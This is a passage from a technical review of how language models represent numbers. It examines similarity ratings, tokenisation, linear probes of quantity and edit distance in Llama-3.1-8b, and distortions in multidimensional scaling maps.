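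The 499,500 pairs of different numbers come from only 1,000 numbers. If the numbers rather than the pairs were the units of evidence, the interval would be about 22 times as wide, from roughly 0.71 to 0.74. No conclusion depends on a difference that small. The choice of models and wording adds more uncertainty, which the bootstrap doesn't measure. For log-linear distance alone, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70b are 0.35 apart.

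### Is every number a single token?

Mixtral-8x22B splits numbers into digits, so it receives 785 as a 7, an 8 and a 5. Marjieh and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that every integer up to 999 is a single token in all six models. Mistral's *Tokenization* documentation page lists the version they used, Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.1, under the same tokenizer as the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Cacioli's token counts show that the smaller model splits numbers into digits. For example, 100 becomes four tokens, one for the leading space and one for each digit.

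The claim fits the Llama models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that newer Llama versions and OpenAI's latest open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already used this scheme, according to *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), so GPT-4o very probably does too.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tokenizer is harder to check. Singh and Strouse list an earlier model, Claude 2.1, as using plain byte pair encoding, which builds tokens out of frequent character sequences, so 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. Willison (2024) noted in a blog entry, *18th April 2024*, that Anthropic had not published any tokenizer. Token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) suggest that two Claude models available in September 2026 group digits in threes, but a model from October 2024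 may have split them differently.

The error about Mixtral means that the range 0–999 doesn't control for tokenisation across all six models, although Marjieh and colleagues intended it to. How digits are grouped into tokens can greatly affect what a model does with numbers. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5's accuracy in adding numbers of seven to nine digits rose from 75.6% to 97.8% when commas made the tokenizer group digits from the right. A difference between Mixtral's matrix and the others could therefore come from its tokenizer.

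Second, string-like structure is less surprising in Mixtral's ratings than in the other models' ratings, because Mixtral receives 785 and 685 as separate digits, so the shared 8 and 5 are already in its input. GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence that models learn how their number tokens are spelled, because edit distance explains more than a third of the variance even though each numeral is very likely a single token.

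Marjieh and colleagues also extended GPT-4o's matrix to 2,000 numbers, past the single-token range. If GPT-4o splits digits from the left in groups of three, as GPT-4 does, 1785 becomes "178" and "5". The pattern continued beyond 1,000 but became broader, and they suggest that tokenisation may be the reason. A simpler possible explanation is that the band predicted by the ratio widens as numbers grow. For example, 317 numbers have a ratio of at least 0.9 to 1,500, compared with 106 for 500. The paper shows the larger matrix only as a picture, without a regression that could distinguish the two explanations.

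### Newer models

The figures above come from the February 2025 preprint by Marjieh and colleagues, who published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. No one appears to have repeated the rating experiment on the chat models of 2025 and 2026, so the balance of 0.51 to 0.12 describes one generation of models.

The closest later work is Opitz and Michail's study of embedding models. In 19 of their 24 models, the similarity between two measurements, such as "5 meters" and "8 meters", instead followed the characters more closely than the numerical distance. They found no clear improvement in the newer models. But embedding models don't answer questions, so the result is weak evidence of how a current chat model would rate the similarity of 785 and 791.

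The most important gap is reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Marjieh and colleagues left them to future work and expect that reasoning could fundamentally change how a model arrives at its ratings. For example, a reasoning model could subtract one number from the other, or write that "similar" should mean "close in value", and then apply that rule to the pair. Its ratings might then form a perfect number line but show only which rule it used.

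Reasoning would probably not remove the problems with the scale itself. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* tested three open models, each at three levels of reasoning effort. On average, more reasoning made their scores only slightly less sensitive to the numbers on the scale. For one model, Qwen3.8 27B, the share of texts that changed category when the range changed rose from 19.1% at the lowest level to 22.0% at the highest.

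## Can both kinds of similarity be read from the model's hidden states?

To study the representations behind the ratings, Marjieh and colleagues tried to recover both the log-linear distance and the edit distance from the same hidden state in Llama-3.1-8b. They did this for only one model because they had limited computing resources.

### Two probes on one hidden state

The researchers used the same rating prompt as before and put "Rating:" at the start of the model's reply, so that the rating had to come next. For 10,000 random pairs of numbers between 0 and 999, they recorded the hidden state at the colon after each of the 32 layers.

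A linear probe turns one of these hidden states, *h*, into a predicted distance:

$$\hat{d} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *w* holds the probe's 4,096 weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts them to bring the predictions as close as possible to the true distances. The integer probe learns to predict the log-linear distance between the two numbers, and the string probe learns to predict their edit distance.

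The researchers fitted probes at every layer with training sets of different sizes, up to 9,500 pairs, and chose layer 25 for the final probes. They plot the test-set correlations as curves, without giving the numbers. If they used these curves to choose the layer, the final results will be too good, but the effect should be small because there are only 32 layers to choose from and the test set is very large. Using the same layer for both probes matters more, because the best layer for quantity may not be the best one for spelling.

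The final test covered the 250,000 pairs formed from 500 numbers in the lower half of the range. Only about 1% of these pairs can have been in the training set, since that set held 9,500 of the million possible pairs. But each number from 0 to 999 appears in about 19 training pairs, so the probes had been trained on the individual numbers.

### The hidden state already contains a comparison

Each hidden state belongs to a pair of numbers, so the probe predicts a distance from a state in which the model may already have compared the two. The experiment therefore does not measure the distance between a stored vector for 785 and one for 791.

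The results imply that the model has done some comparison of the two numbers. If the hidden state merely stored them side by side, in any format, a weighted sum of its entries would be some function of the first number plus some function of the second. Such a sum can reflect that small numbers have a low ratio to almost everything else, but not how the two numbers relate to each other. For numbers spread evenly over a range, the best sum of this kind accounts for 4/9 of the variance in the ratio, so its correlation with log-linear distance is at most 2/3, or about 0.67, whereas the integer probe reaches 0.917.

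The limit is far lower for edit distance because nearly all numerals have about the same average edit distance from the others. The string probe reaches 0.650. By layer 25, then, the model has combined the two numbers in ways that reflect both measures.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found similar evidence for quantity. They asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was written in scientific notation, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580. One probe used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers. For all seven open models, this probe identified the larger number more accurately than predicting each number's size separately and comparing the two predictions. Again, the final hidden state seems to contain a relation between the numbers as well as the numbers themselves.

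### Does string similarity leak into the integer probe?

Marjieh and colleagues report how strongly each probe's predictions correlate with both theoretical distances:

| | Log-linear distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Integer probe | 0.917 | 0.393 |
| String probe | 0.527 | 0.650 |

Each probe correlates best with its own target, but also substantially with the other probe's target. The researchers conclude that string similarities "bleed into" the integer probe, and cite as evidence the lines beside the diagonal in the matrix of its predictions. The maps they drew from each matrix separate the two kinds of similarity more cleanly than the correlations do.

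Some correlation with the other target is unavoidable, because the two distances correlate at 0.266 with each other. If the integer probe followed log-linear distance apart from unrelated errors, its correlation with edit distance would be 0.917 × 0.266, or 0.244. The actual figure is 0.393. A partial correlation measures the excess by removing what each variable shares with log-linear distance. With *I* for the integer probe, *E* for edit distance and *L* for log-linear distance, it is:

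$$r_{IE \cdot L} = \frac{r_{IE} - r_{IL}\, r_{EL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{IL}^2)(1-r_{EL}^2)}} = \frac{0.393 - 0.917 \times 0.266}{\sqrt{(1-0.917^2)(1-0.266^2)}} \approx 0.39$$

The same calculation for the string probe and log-linear distance, with edit distance held constant, gives 0.48. If the cross-correlations arose only because the two measures overlap, both partial correlations would be close to zero. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because the standard error would be about 0.04 even if only the 500 numbers, rather than the 250,000 pairs, counted as independent observations.

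The integer probe mostly predicts log-linear distance, as intended. Log-linear distance alone accounts for 84.1% of the variance in its predictions, and adding edit distance raises this to only 86.5%. The string probe predicts a mixture of the two distances. Edit distance alone accounts for 42.3% of the variance in its predictions, and adding log-linear distance raises this to 55.7%.

But information about one kind of similarity can leak into a probe for the other even if the model doesn't mix the two, because training rewards a probe for using any information that improves its predictions. Numbers that are close in value are somewhat more likely to share digits, so a string probe that detects shared digits poorly can improve its score by using closeness in value. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested this problem with probes for properties of text. In one setting, the probes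 predicted whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, and in the training data, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then changed only the opinion of the food. For one model, this moved the predicted score for service by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe, although the probes were about equally accurate. The effect mostly disappeared when the two opinions were unrelated in the training data.

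Marjieh and colleagues' two distances overlap much less, with a correlation of 0.266. For two balanced yes/no properties, that correlation would mean agreement in 63% of cases. When Klein used 70% agreement, the shift was at most 14% of the gap in three of four settings, but it still reached 54% for the restaurant reviews.

We can estimate how much of the leak this could explain. Suppose the hidden state stored a separate noisy copy of each distance, with unrelated noise. The best possible probe for either distance would still use the other copy a little. If we choose the noise so that these probes reach the observed correlations of 0.917 and 0.650 with their own targets, we can calculate how strongly each probe correlates with the other's target.

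| | Integer probe and edit distance | String probe and log-linear distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation if the probe followed only its target | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with separate noisy copies | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Observed correlation | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Partial correlation with separate noisy copies | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Observed partial correlation | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On this account, the way probes work could explain more than half of the string probe's partial correlation but almost none of the integer probe's. The integer probe already predicts its target so well that it gains little from edit distance. Its partial correlation, though smaller, is therefore better evidence that the model itself mixes the two kinds of similarity.

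The evidence is still not conclusive. The partial correlation removes only a linear relation with log-linear distance. If the integer probe's predictions rise more steeply for numbers that are close together, the remaining curvature could correlate with edit distance, because nearby numbers often share digits. A component that repeats every 10 or 100 would also correlate with edit distance without involving spelling. Controlling for several measures of quantity would address the first problem. Training the probes on pairs for which the two distances are uncorrelated, as Klein's results suggest, would show how much of the leak comes from training.

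The two probes' predictions also correlate with each other at 0.667. The two theoretical distances can account for about 0.57 of this, which leaves a partial correlation of about 0.42. The probes evidently share something that neither distance describes. It could be the rating the model is about to give, or a feature such as the number of digits.

### Is quantity represented more strongly than spelling?

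The scores of 0.917 for quantity and 0.650 for spelling do not show that the model represents quantity more strongly, because accuracy depends on how easy a property is to extract, not on how much of the hidden state it accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Decodability* that such scores are not comparable. In a speech model, they could identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3% accuracy, but could not tell from these figures which contributed more to the hidden states.

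Their alternative is to predict the hidden state from the properties, then remove one property at a time and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. For number pairs, this would mean predicting all 4,096 entries of the hidden state from the log-linear distance and the edit distance together. The results for the two distances would be on the same scale, and the method would account for their overlap. Marjieh and colleagues used probes only in the usual direction, predicting the distances from the hidden state.

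The string probe's lower score doesn't show that information about spelling is missing, either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes probes that recovered grammatical structure more accurately when they weren't restricted to weighted sums. Edit distance is probably also easier to recover without that restriction, because it depends on the smallest of several possible numbers of edits. A model could represent which digits match without adding up the matches into a single quantity that a linear probe can extract.

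### Could the probes have memorised the answers?

A probe with 4,096 weights, fitted by least squares to 9,500 training pairs, would explain about 43% of the variance in random targets on those pairs. That fit would not carry over to new pairs, which is why the test on new pairs matters.

Testing a probe on new pairs does not rule out every kind of memorisation, because the probe has already seen the individual numbers. To test for memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*) assigned each word a random part of speech and trained a probe to predict it. Since the assignments were arbitrary, a probe could succeed only by memorising them. On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted the real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random ones with 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real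 ones and 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and treat a probe with low selectivity as weak evidence about the model.

Marjieh and colleagues report no such control. A suitable one would shuffle the numbers, so that 785 might stand for 12 and 791 for 604, and train a probe to predict the log-linear distances between the shuffled values. A linear probe could reach a correlation of at most 0.67 by memorising a separate contribution for each number. Memorising individual numbers therefore can't fully explain the integer probe's correlation of 0.917, but a control would show how much it contributes.

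*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks of this kind because they remove the ambiguity of real language. A word keeps the same random label even in contexts where its part of speech changes, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label. This objection is weaker for number pairs, because both theoretical distances depend only on the two numerals, not their context.

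### Present in the hidden state, but does the model use it?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Yuchi and colleagues found that a probe on the hidden states of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8b identified the larger of two numerals in different notations 94.81% of the time. The model's own answers were right only 55.06% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

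The probe had some advantage over the model, because it was trained on the task and the model was given only one worked example. After fine-tuning on the same task, the model answered correctly 96.44% of the time. But the original gap shows that a model can compute a comparison and still fail to use it in its answer.

Marjieh and colleagues took the hidden state at the colon directly before the rating, where information about similarity would be useful. This makes it more plausible that the model uses the information, but doesn't prove it. Almost all ratings, such as 0.8, begin with a 0, and the digit that expresses the judgment comes later. When the model produces that digit, it can draw on the hidden state at the colon or go back to the two numbers in the prompt. The probes can't show which of these it does.

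A probe's weights also don't identify the part of the hidden state that matters. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while using different directions in the hidden state, and the model may use none of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on a probe for whether a statement is true. They broke the model's hidden states down into thousands of features and ranked them by how closely they lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer between true and false for up to 27% of statements. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped it for 6%,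 and removing random features flipped it for 1%.

Showing that a model uses a representation requires changing it and observing the output. Several researchers have done this for numbers and related quantities:

- *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that altering the parts of the hidden state that carry the logarithmic difference between two numbers, and between their units, steered a model's comparisons of lengths. This worked better than altering the parts that carry each quantity's overall size.
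- *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a single direction in the hidden state that controls which of two numbers a model treats as larger, even though the numbers form a curve there.
- Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, added noise to the parts of the hidden state that represent dates and durations. The models got worse at reasoning about time, while the same noise in random parts had almost no effect.

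These results make it more credible that models use something like the integer probe's direction when they compare sizes, but none of them concerns edit distance. Marjieh and colleagues leave interventions to future work. A simple one would shift the hidden state along the string probe's direction and check whether the rating for 785 and 685 changes while the rating for 699 and 700, which are close in value but share no digits, stays the same.

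### One prompt and one model

Marjieh and colleagues trained and tested their probes on a single wording of the question. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows why this could matter. Noël looked for the direction in hidden states that separates prompts announcing a test from ordinary ones, using many wordings around identical tasks. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction, while directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The size of the effect may not carry over to Marjieh's probes, because Noël didn't study numbers and found his directions by subtracting one average hidden state from another, not by fitting a probe to a target. But it would be easy to check whether probes trained on "how similar" still work when the prompt asks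 how close two numbers are.

The evidence that quantity can be read from hidden states extends beyond one model. Yuchi and colleagues' probes identified the larger number between 93.5% and 98.9% of the time in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For edit distance between two numbers, the evidence from probes at the rating position comes only from Llama-3.1-8b.

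## What do multidimensional scaling maps of numbers show, and what do they distort?

Marjieh and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map from each probe's predictions for the 500 numbers in the lower half of the range. On the integer probe's map, the numbers follow a scale that reflects numerical distance. On the string probe's map, they form a nonlinear pattern that reflects edit distance, so numerals that share digits tend to be close together. The researchers conclude that the probes "nicely dissociate" the two kinds of similarity. But each map reduces about 125,000 distances to two dimensions, and this reduction produces some of the visible pattern.

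### How the method finds positions

Stress measures the mismatch between the given dissimilarities $\delta_{ij}$ and the distances $d_{ij}$ on the map:

$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(\delta_{ij}-d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}\delta_{ij}^2}}$$

A stress of 0 means that the map reproduces every dissimilarity exactly. The search for the best-fitting map dates back to Kruskal's 1964 paper, *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*. Nonmetric scaling, like Shepard's program, fits only the order of the dissimilarities, while metric scaling fits their values.

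No formula gives the lowest-stress map directly, so a program starts from some arrangement of the points and keeps moving them to reduce the stress. It can get stuck in an arrangement that small moves can't improve, even though a better one exists. Marjieh and colleagues used the Python library scikit-learn. Around that time, its *MDS* tool produced a metric map in two dimensions by default, ran from four starting arrangements and kept the result with the lowest stress.

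Classical scaling is an older method that needs no search. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, set out the steps. First square all the dissimilarities to get a matrix $D_2$. Then subtract from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add back the overall mean, and multiply by −½:

$$S = -\tfrac{1}{2} H D_2 H, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$$

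If the dissimilarities are straight-line distances, *S* holds the dot products of the points' positions, measured from their common centre. Each eigenvector of *S* then gives every item a position along one direction, and its eigenvalue measures how widely the items spread in that direction. A two-dimensional map keeps the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue.

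Rotating or flipping a map leaves its distances unchanged, so neither mapping method can determine the orientation. If the large numbers end up on the right, that is an accident of the calculation, and the two axes don't represent two properties of numbers.

The researcher chooses the number of dimensions, often two because a two-dimensional map fits on a page. Adding a dimension never worsens the best possible fit, so it is useful to check how much the stress falls with each one.

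### A straight line that comes out curved

Under the log-linear distance, which the integer probe learned to predict, 1 and 10 are 0.90 apart, 10 and 100 are 0.90 apart, and 1 and 100 are 0.99 apart. Although the formula depends only on the gap between two numbers on a logarithmic scale, a map can't place these three numbers on a straight line at the right distances, because 1 and 100 would have to be 1.80 apart. The distances instead form a nearly equilateral triangle, with an angle of 67 degrees at 10. Adding 999 makes a nearly regular tetrahedron, which a flat map can't show without distortion. In general, representing the log-linear distances among *n* numbers exactly requires *n* − 1 dimensions.

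This happens because no distance can exceed 1. It also happens with larger numbers. The distance from 100 to 200 is 0.50, as is the distance from 200 to 400, but the distance from 100 to 400 is only 0.75, which makes an angle of 97 degrees at 200.

Classical scaling of the log-linear distances among 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gives these positions:

| Number | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.26 |
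| 2 | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| 8 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The map places the numbers along a U-shaped curve. On a logarithmic number line, 16 is four times as far from 1 as 2 is, but on the map it is only 2.4 times as far. The stress is about 0.11, so the map represents the input distances reasonably well. The line was bent before the scaling, by the formula that converts differences of logarithms into distances, because those distances level off as the differences grow.

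Diaconis and colleagues proved that this happens in general for evenly spaced points on a line. They encountered it when mapping how often 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed across 669 votes in 2005. They converted each rate of disagreement *d* into 1 − exp(−*d*) because they trusted small distances more than large ones. This is the same function as the log-linear distance, with *d* in place of the difference of logarithms. Their three-dimensional map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

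For a single line of evenly spaced points, with *x* running from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, they found that the two map coordinates are close to multiples of

$$\sin\big(3.67(x-\tfrac12)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(6.39(x-\tfrac12)\big)$$

Plotting the two coordinates against each other gives a horseshoe. The points are in the correct order along the curve, but the curve doesn't show which end comes first. The horizontal coordinate is less reliable because it peaks about 93% of the way along the line and then decreases, so the items at the ends of the line are not the ones furthest to the side.

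The proof doesn't apply exactly to the map of numbers. It centres the values of 1 − exp(−*d*) without squaring them, and it assumes even spacing, whereas integers get closer together toward the upper end of a logarithmic scale. But the small example above uses squared distances and still bends. Since the integer probe's predictions follow log-linear distance so closely, a map of them must look much like a map of the formula, so a bend in it would give us no information about Llama-3.1-8b.

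Nonmetric scaling does not solve the problem, because a straight line and an arc can both fit perfectly in two dimensions. The line fits because the log-linear distance puts pairs in the same order as the difference of logarithms does. If points sit at even intervals along an arc no longer than a semicircle, the distances between them also have the same order as on a straight line, so the arc fits equally well.

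In *Probing LLM Numeracy*, an undated student paper from Princeton, Nimonkar had GPT-4 rate the similarity of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 19 and applied nonmetric scaling to the ratings. The map showed what Nimonkar calls a curved number line, while a map of adults' ratings had a more complex structure. Nimonkar compares GPT-4's map to those of kindergarteners and third graders. The curve doesn't support this comparison, which depends on the order of the numbers. That order does seem solid, since only the pairs 16 and 18, and 17 and 19, broke the sequence when Nimonkar grouped the numbers by their positions on the map.

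### Why shared digits don't fit on a page

The string map has a worse problem because the ten numerals from 780 to 789 are all one edit apart, and a flat map can place at most three points equally far from one another, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Four points need three dimensions, and each further point needs one more, so ten points need nine.

When ten numerals are all at distance 1 from each other, one of the best flat maps puts nine in a ring and the tenth in the middle. The distances on the map then range from 0.46, between neighbours on the ring, to 1.31 across it, and the stress is 0.33. Any numeral could take any of the ten positions equally well, so the map is misleading when it makes the middle one look most typical and neighbours on the ring look especially similar.

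No map, in any number of dimensions, can reproduce every edit distance exactly. In the sequence 785, 786, 796, 795, each numeral is one edit from the next, and 795 is one edit from 785. But 785 and 796 are two edits apart, so 786 and 795 must both lie exactly halfway between them. That would put 786 and 795 at the same point, although they are also two edits apart.

To calculate what classical scaling would do with spelling alone, we can simplify the problem slightly by writing the numbers as 000 to 499 and counting only substitutions. Classical scaling would then find 22 main directions, of which a flat map can show only two. Four come from the first digit, which takes five values, and nine each come from the tens and units digits, which take ten values each. The four first-digit directions are equally strong, and each has about twice the eigenvalue of any of the other 18.

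A map of the numbers below 500 will tend to group them by their hundreds digit even if all three digits count equally in the distances. The grouping comes from the choice of range, which includes only five hundreds digits but all ten units digits. With all the strings from 000 to 999, the three positions would tie, and the map would show an arbitrary two of 27 equally strong directions.

When so many directions are nearly tied, a small added influence can determine which ones the map shows. Log-linear distance is one such influence on the string probe's predictions, so some of the string map's layout could reflect quantity.

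Reducing the distances to two dimensions also helps explain why the maps seem to separate quantity and spelling better than the correlations do. The integer probe's predictions contain only a weak trace of edit distance, spread over many directions, so a two-dimensional map shows almost none of it. The clean scale fairly represents the strongest pattern in those predictions, but it is poor evidence that edit distance is absent from them.

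### Testing a shape instead of looking for one

An ordinary map doesn't say whether a line, an arc or a circle would have fitted the data better. Tiblias and colleagues developed supervised multidimensional scaling to answer that question. The researcher proposes a shape by writing down the distance that two labels should have on it. For a straight line, this is the difference between the labels. For dates on a circle, with each date *y* running from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, it is the length of the straight chord between them:

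$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta_{ij},\, 1-\delta_{ij})\big), \qquad \delta_{ij} = |y_i-y_j|$$

Classical scaling turns these ideal distances into ideal positions. A linear regression then learns to predict the positions from the model's hidden states, much as a probe predicts a single number. The researcher computes the stress between the predicted and ideal distances on examples the regression hasn't seen, and repeats the procedure for each candidate shape.

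Tiblias and colleagues gave models short stories about three people, saying for example on which date each person took a bus, and ended each story with the beginning of an answer ("The first person that took a bus was"). In the main instruction-tuned models, dates fitted a circle best, durations from one day to four years fitted a logarithmic line, and events of the twentieth century fitted a semicircle. The best-fitting shape also depended on the question, and the same dates formed clusters when the models had to pick the person who did something in a particular season.

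The margins vary considerably. The table gives some scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, measured as the negative logarithm of the stress, so higher is better.

| Candidate shape | Dates | Durations | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.854 | 1.866 | 1.808 |
| Logarithmic line | 1.225 | 2.943 | 1.743 |
| Semicircle | 2.146 | 2.103 | 1.985 |
| Circle | 2.268 | 1.865 | 1.710 |

The logarithmic line is clearly the best fit for durations, the closest case to plain numbers. But Tiblias and colleagues point out that the durations in their stories were themselves spaced logarithmically, so the compression could be an artefact of the dataset. For events, the semicircle fits only slightly better than the other shapes, though it stayed ahead when they resampled the data 500 times. Even the best-fitting shape can fit loosely. A score of 2.268 means a stress of about 0.10 by their formula, which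 leaves out the square root, or 0.32 with the root included.

Two of their checks are worth copying. They shuffled the labels to remove any structure, and the fit usually became much worse. For times of day, however, a circle scored only 1.21 with the real labels and 0.99 with shuffled ones, so the evidence that times form a circle at the end of the prompt is weak. They also asked about warm and cold months, which gives only two labels. A line, a logarithmic line, a semicircle and a pair of clusters all scored exactly 6.306, because two labels have only one distance between them to match.

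Supervised scaling avoids the horseshoe problem in one respect, because it can test a straight line and the curve on the same data. But as with other probes, a good fit to a semicircle shows only that weighted sums of the hidden state's entries can recover the semicircle's two coordinates. The rest of the hidden state may be arranged quite differently. The method also tests only the shapes the researcher lists. Edit distance could be included, but not in the three dimensions that Tiblias and colleagues used, where at most four clusters can be equally far apart.

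### What to ask of a published map

Stress is the first thing to check in a map, but Marjieh and colleagues' preprint gives no value for either map. NCSS's *Multidimensional Scaling*, a manual for statistical software, repeats Kruskal's advice that 0.20 is poor, 0.10 fair and 0.05 good, but warns against treating such values as a fixed standard. PRIMER-e, which makes software for ecologists, explains that stress rises with more data and with fewer dimensions. A stress of 0.15 is therefore more impressive for 500 numbers than for ten. Low stress means only that the map represents the distances well, as the U-shaped map of 1 to 16 shows.

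It also helps to know the stress in three or four dimensions, and whether other starting arrangements give the same map. The second check has become easier to overlook because scikit-learn 1.9 cut the default number of starts from four to one.

Two maps can match well even when the dissimilarities for individual pairs disagree, so claims that maps agree need to be checked against the full dissimilarity matrices. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, compared maps made from language models' hidden states with maps of human judgments. For tastes, the maps matched well after rotation, but the dissimilarities behind them agreed less well than they did for colour, pitch or emotion.

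The most informative check is to run the same program on simulated data. For the integer map, the input would be the exact log-linear distances among 0 to 499. Any bend that appears in both the simulated map and the published one comes from the formula, not the language model. For the string map, the input would be pure edit distances, and then edit distances mixed with enough log-linear distance and noise to reproduce the probe's two correlations. If the mixture gives a map like the published one and pure edit distance doesn't, then the "string" map partly reflects quantity.

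## What do distances between the numbers' own activations show?

Marjieh and colleagues' ratings and probes all concern pairs of numbers. Other researchers have measured the distances between the hidden states of single numbers, without asking the model to compare them. Most of these studies examine whether a model spaces numbers evenly or logarithmically.

### Human-like effects for the numbers 1 to 9

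People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together (the distance effect), when both are large (the size effect) and when their ratio is near 1 (the ratio effect). In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) looked for these effects in six small models, including BERT and GPT-2. Since the models have no reaction times, the researchers assumed that two numbers are harder to tell apart when their hidden states point in more similar directions.

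On that assumption, all six models showed a distance effect. A straight line relating similarity to numerical difference had an average R² of 0.95. The ratio effect was weaker, at 0.79. The size effect was strong for digits (0.84) but much weaker for number words such as "three" (0.60) and "Three" (0.52).

These results suggest that the models put small numbers roughly in order, but they are little evidence of how the numbers are spaced. Shah and colleagues averaged the similarities for each difference from 1 to 8. Even if a model placed 1 to 9 on a perfectly logarithmic line, with similarity falling steadily with distance along it, those averages would fit a straight line with an R² of 0.99. The distance effect therefore doesn't show whether the spacing is logarithmic or even.

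The size effect has a worse problem, because the researchers averaged over all pairs with the same smaller number. Pairs whose smaller number is 1 are 4.5 apart on average, while the only pair whose smaller number is 8 is 1 apart. Numbers spaced evenly along a line would therefore produce a perfect "size effect" with no compression. A fair test would compare pairs with equal differences, such as 1 and 2 against 8 and 9.

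The researchers also used multidimensional scaling to place the numbers on a line. The positions correlated with the logarithms of the numbers at 0.56 on average, and at 0.83 for GPT-2 with numbers written as digits. But evenly spaced positions for the numbers 1 to 9 would correlate with the logarithms at about 0.95, so even 0.83 is not evidence that the spacing is logarithmic rather than even.

### Two meanings of "linear"

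The dispute over spacing stems largely from the title of a paper by Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They gave two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B 9,000 addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. Linear probes recovered the numbers well from every layer, and probes with an extra hidden layer did no better.

Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict log₂ of the number in every experiment, because the raw values covered too wide a range for stable regression. "Linearly" in their title means that a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries recovers the value. Equal steps in that sum would correspond to equal ratios between numbers, so the result fits logarithmic spacing at least as well as even spacing. Later papers nonetheless took it as support for even spacing. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, for example,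 mistakenly describes the probes as working best with a linear target rather than a logarithmic one.

The high R² is also limited evidence that the probe recovers exact values. With equal numbers of problems for each length from two to ten digits, a probe that detected only the number of digits could explain about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. In the earliest layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions clustered by length, but they were much more exact by layer 10.

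Zhu and colleagues also trained control probes to predict a random number with the same number of digits as the real one. These did consistently worse than the original probes, so the hidden states carry information about a number's value beyond its length. But the original probes were far from exact, and at every layer less than half of their predictions came within 1% of the true number.

### Spacing along the main direction

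Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most. Unlike a probe, it doesn't use the numbers' values. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) used PCA to measure the spacing between numbers.

The researchers took numbers from groups around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. Each prompt listed a few numbers set equal to themselves and ended with a new number and an equals sign, where they recorded the model's hidden state. They kept only the cases where the model then repeated the new number.

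They then reported three measures. The explained variance is the share of all variation that lies along the main direction. Spearman's ρ, a correlation of ranks, shows how well positions along that direction follow numerical order. The third measure, β, describes how the gaps between groups change. If $\bar f_i$ is the average position of the group around $10^i$, then

$$\bar f_{i+1} - \bar f_i \approx \alpha \beta^i$$

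Evenly spaced numbers give β = 10, because each power of ten is ten times further along than the last. Logarithmic spacing gives β = 1, and a β below 1 means even stronger compression. Values between 1 and 10 correspond to a power law, in which position grows as the number raised to the power log₁₀ β (0.30 for β = 2).

As a control, the researchers replaced the numbers with random letter strings of matching lengths. They also repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), a supervised method that finds the direction most closely related to the numbers' values.

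| Model | ρ, numbers (PCA) | ρ, letters (PCA) | Explained variance, numbers / letters | β, numbers (PCA) | β, numbers (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.24 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.31 / 0.16 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
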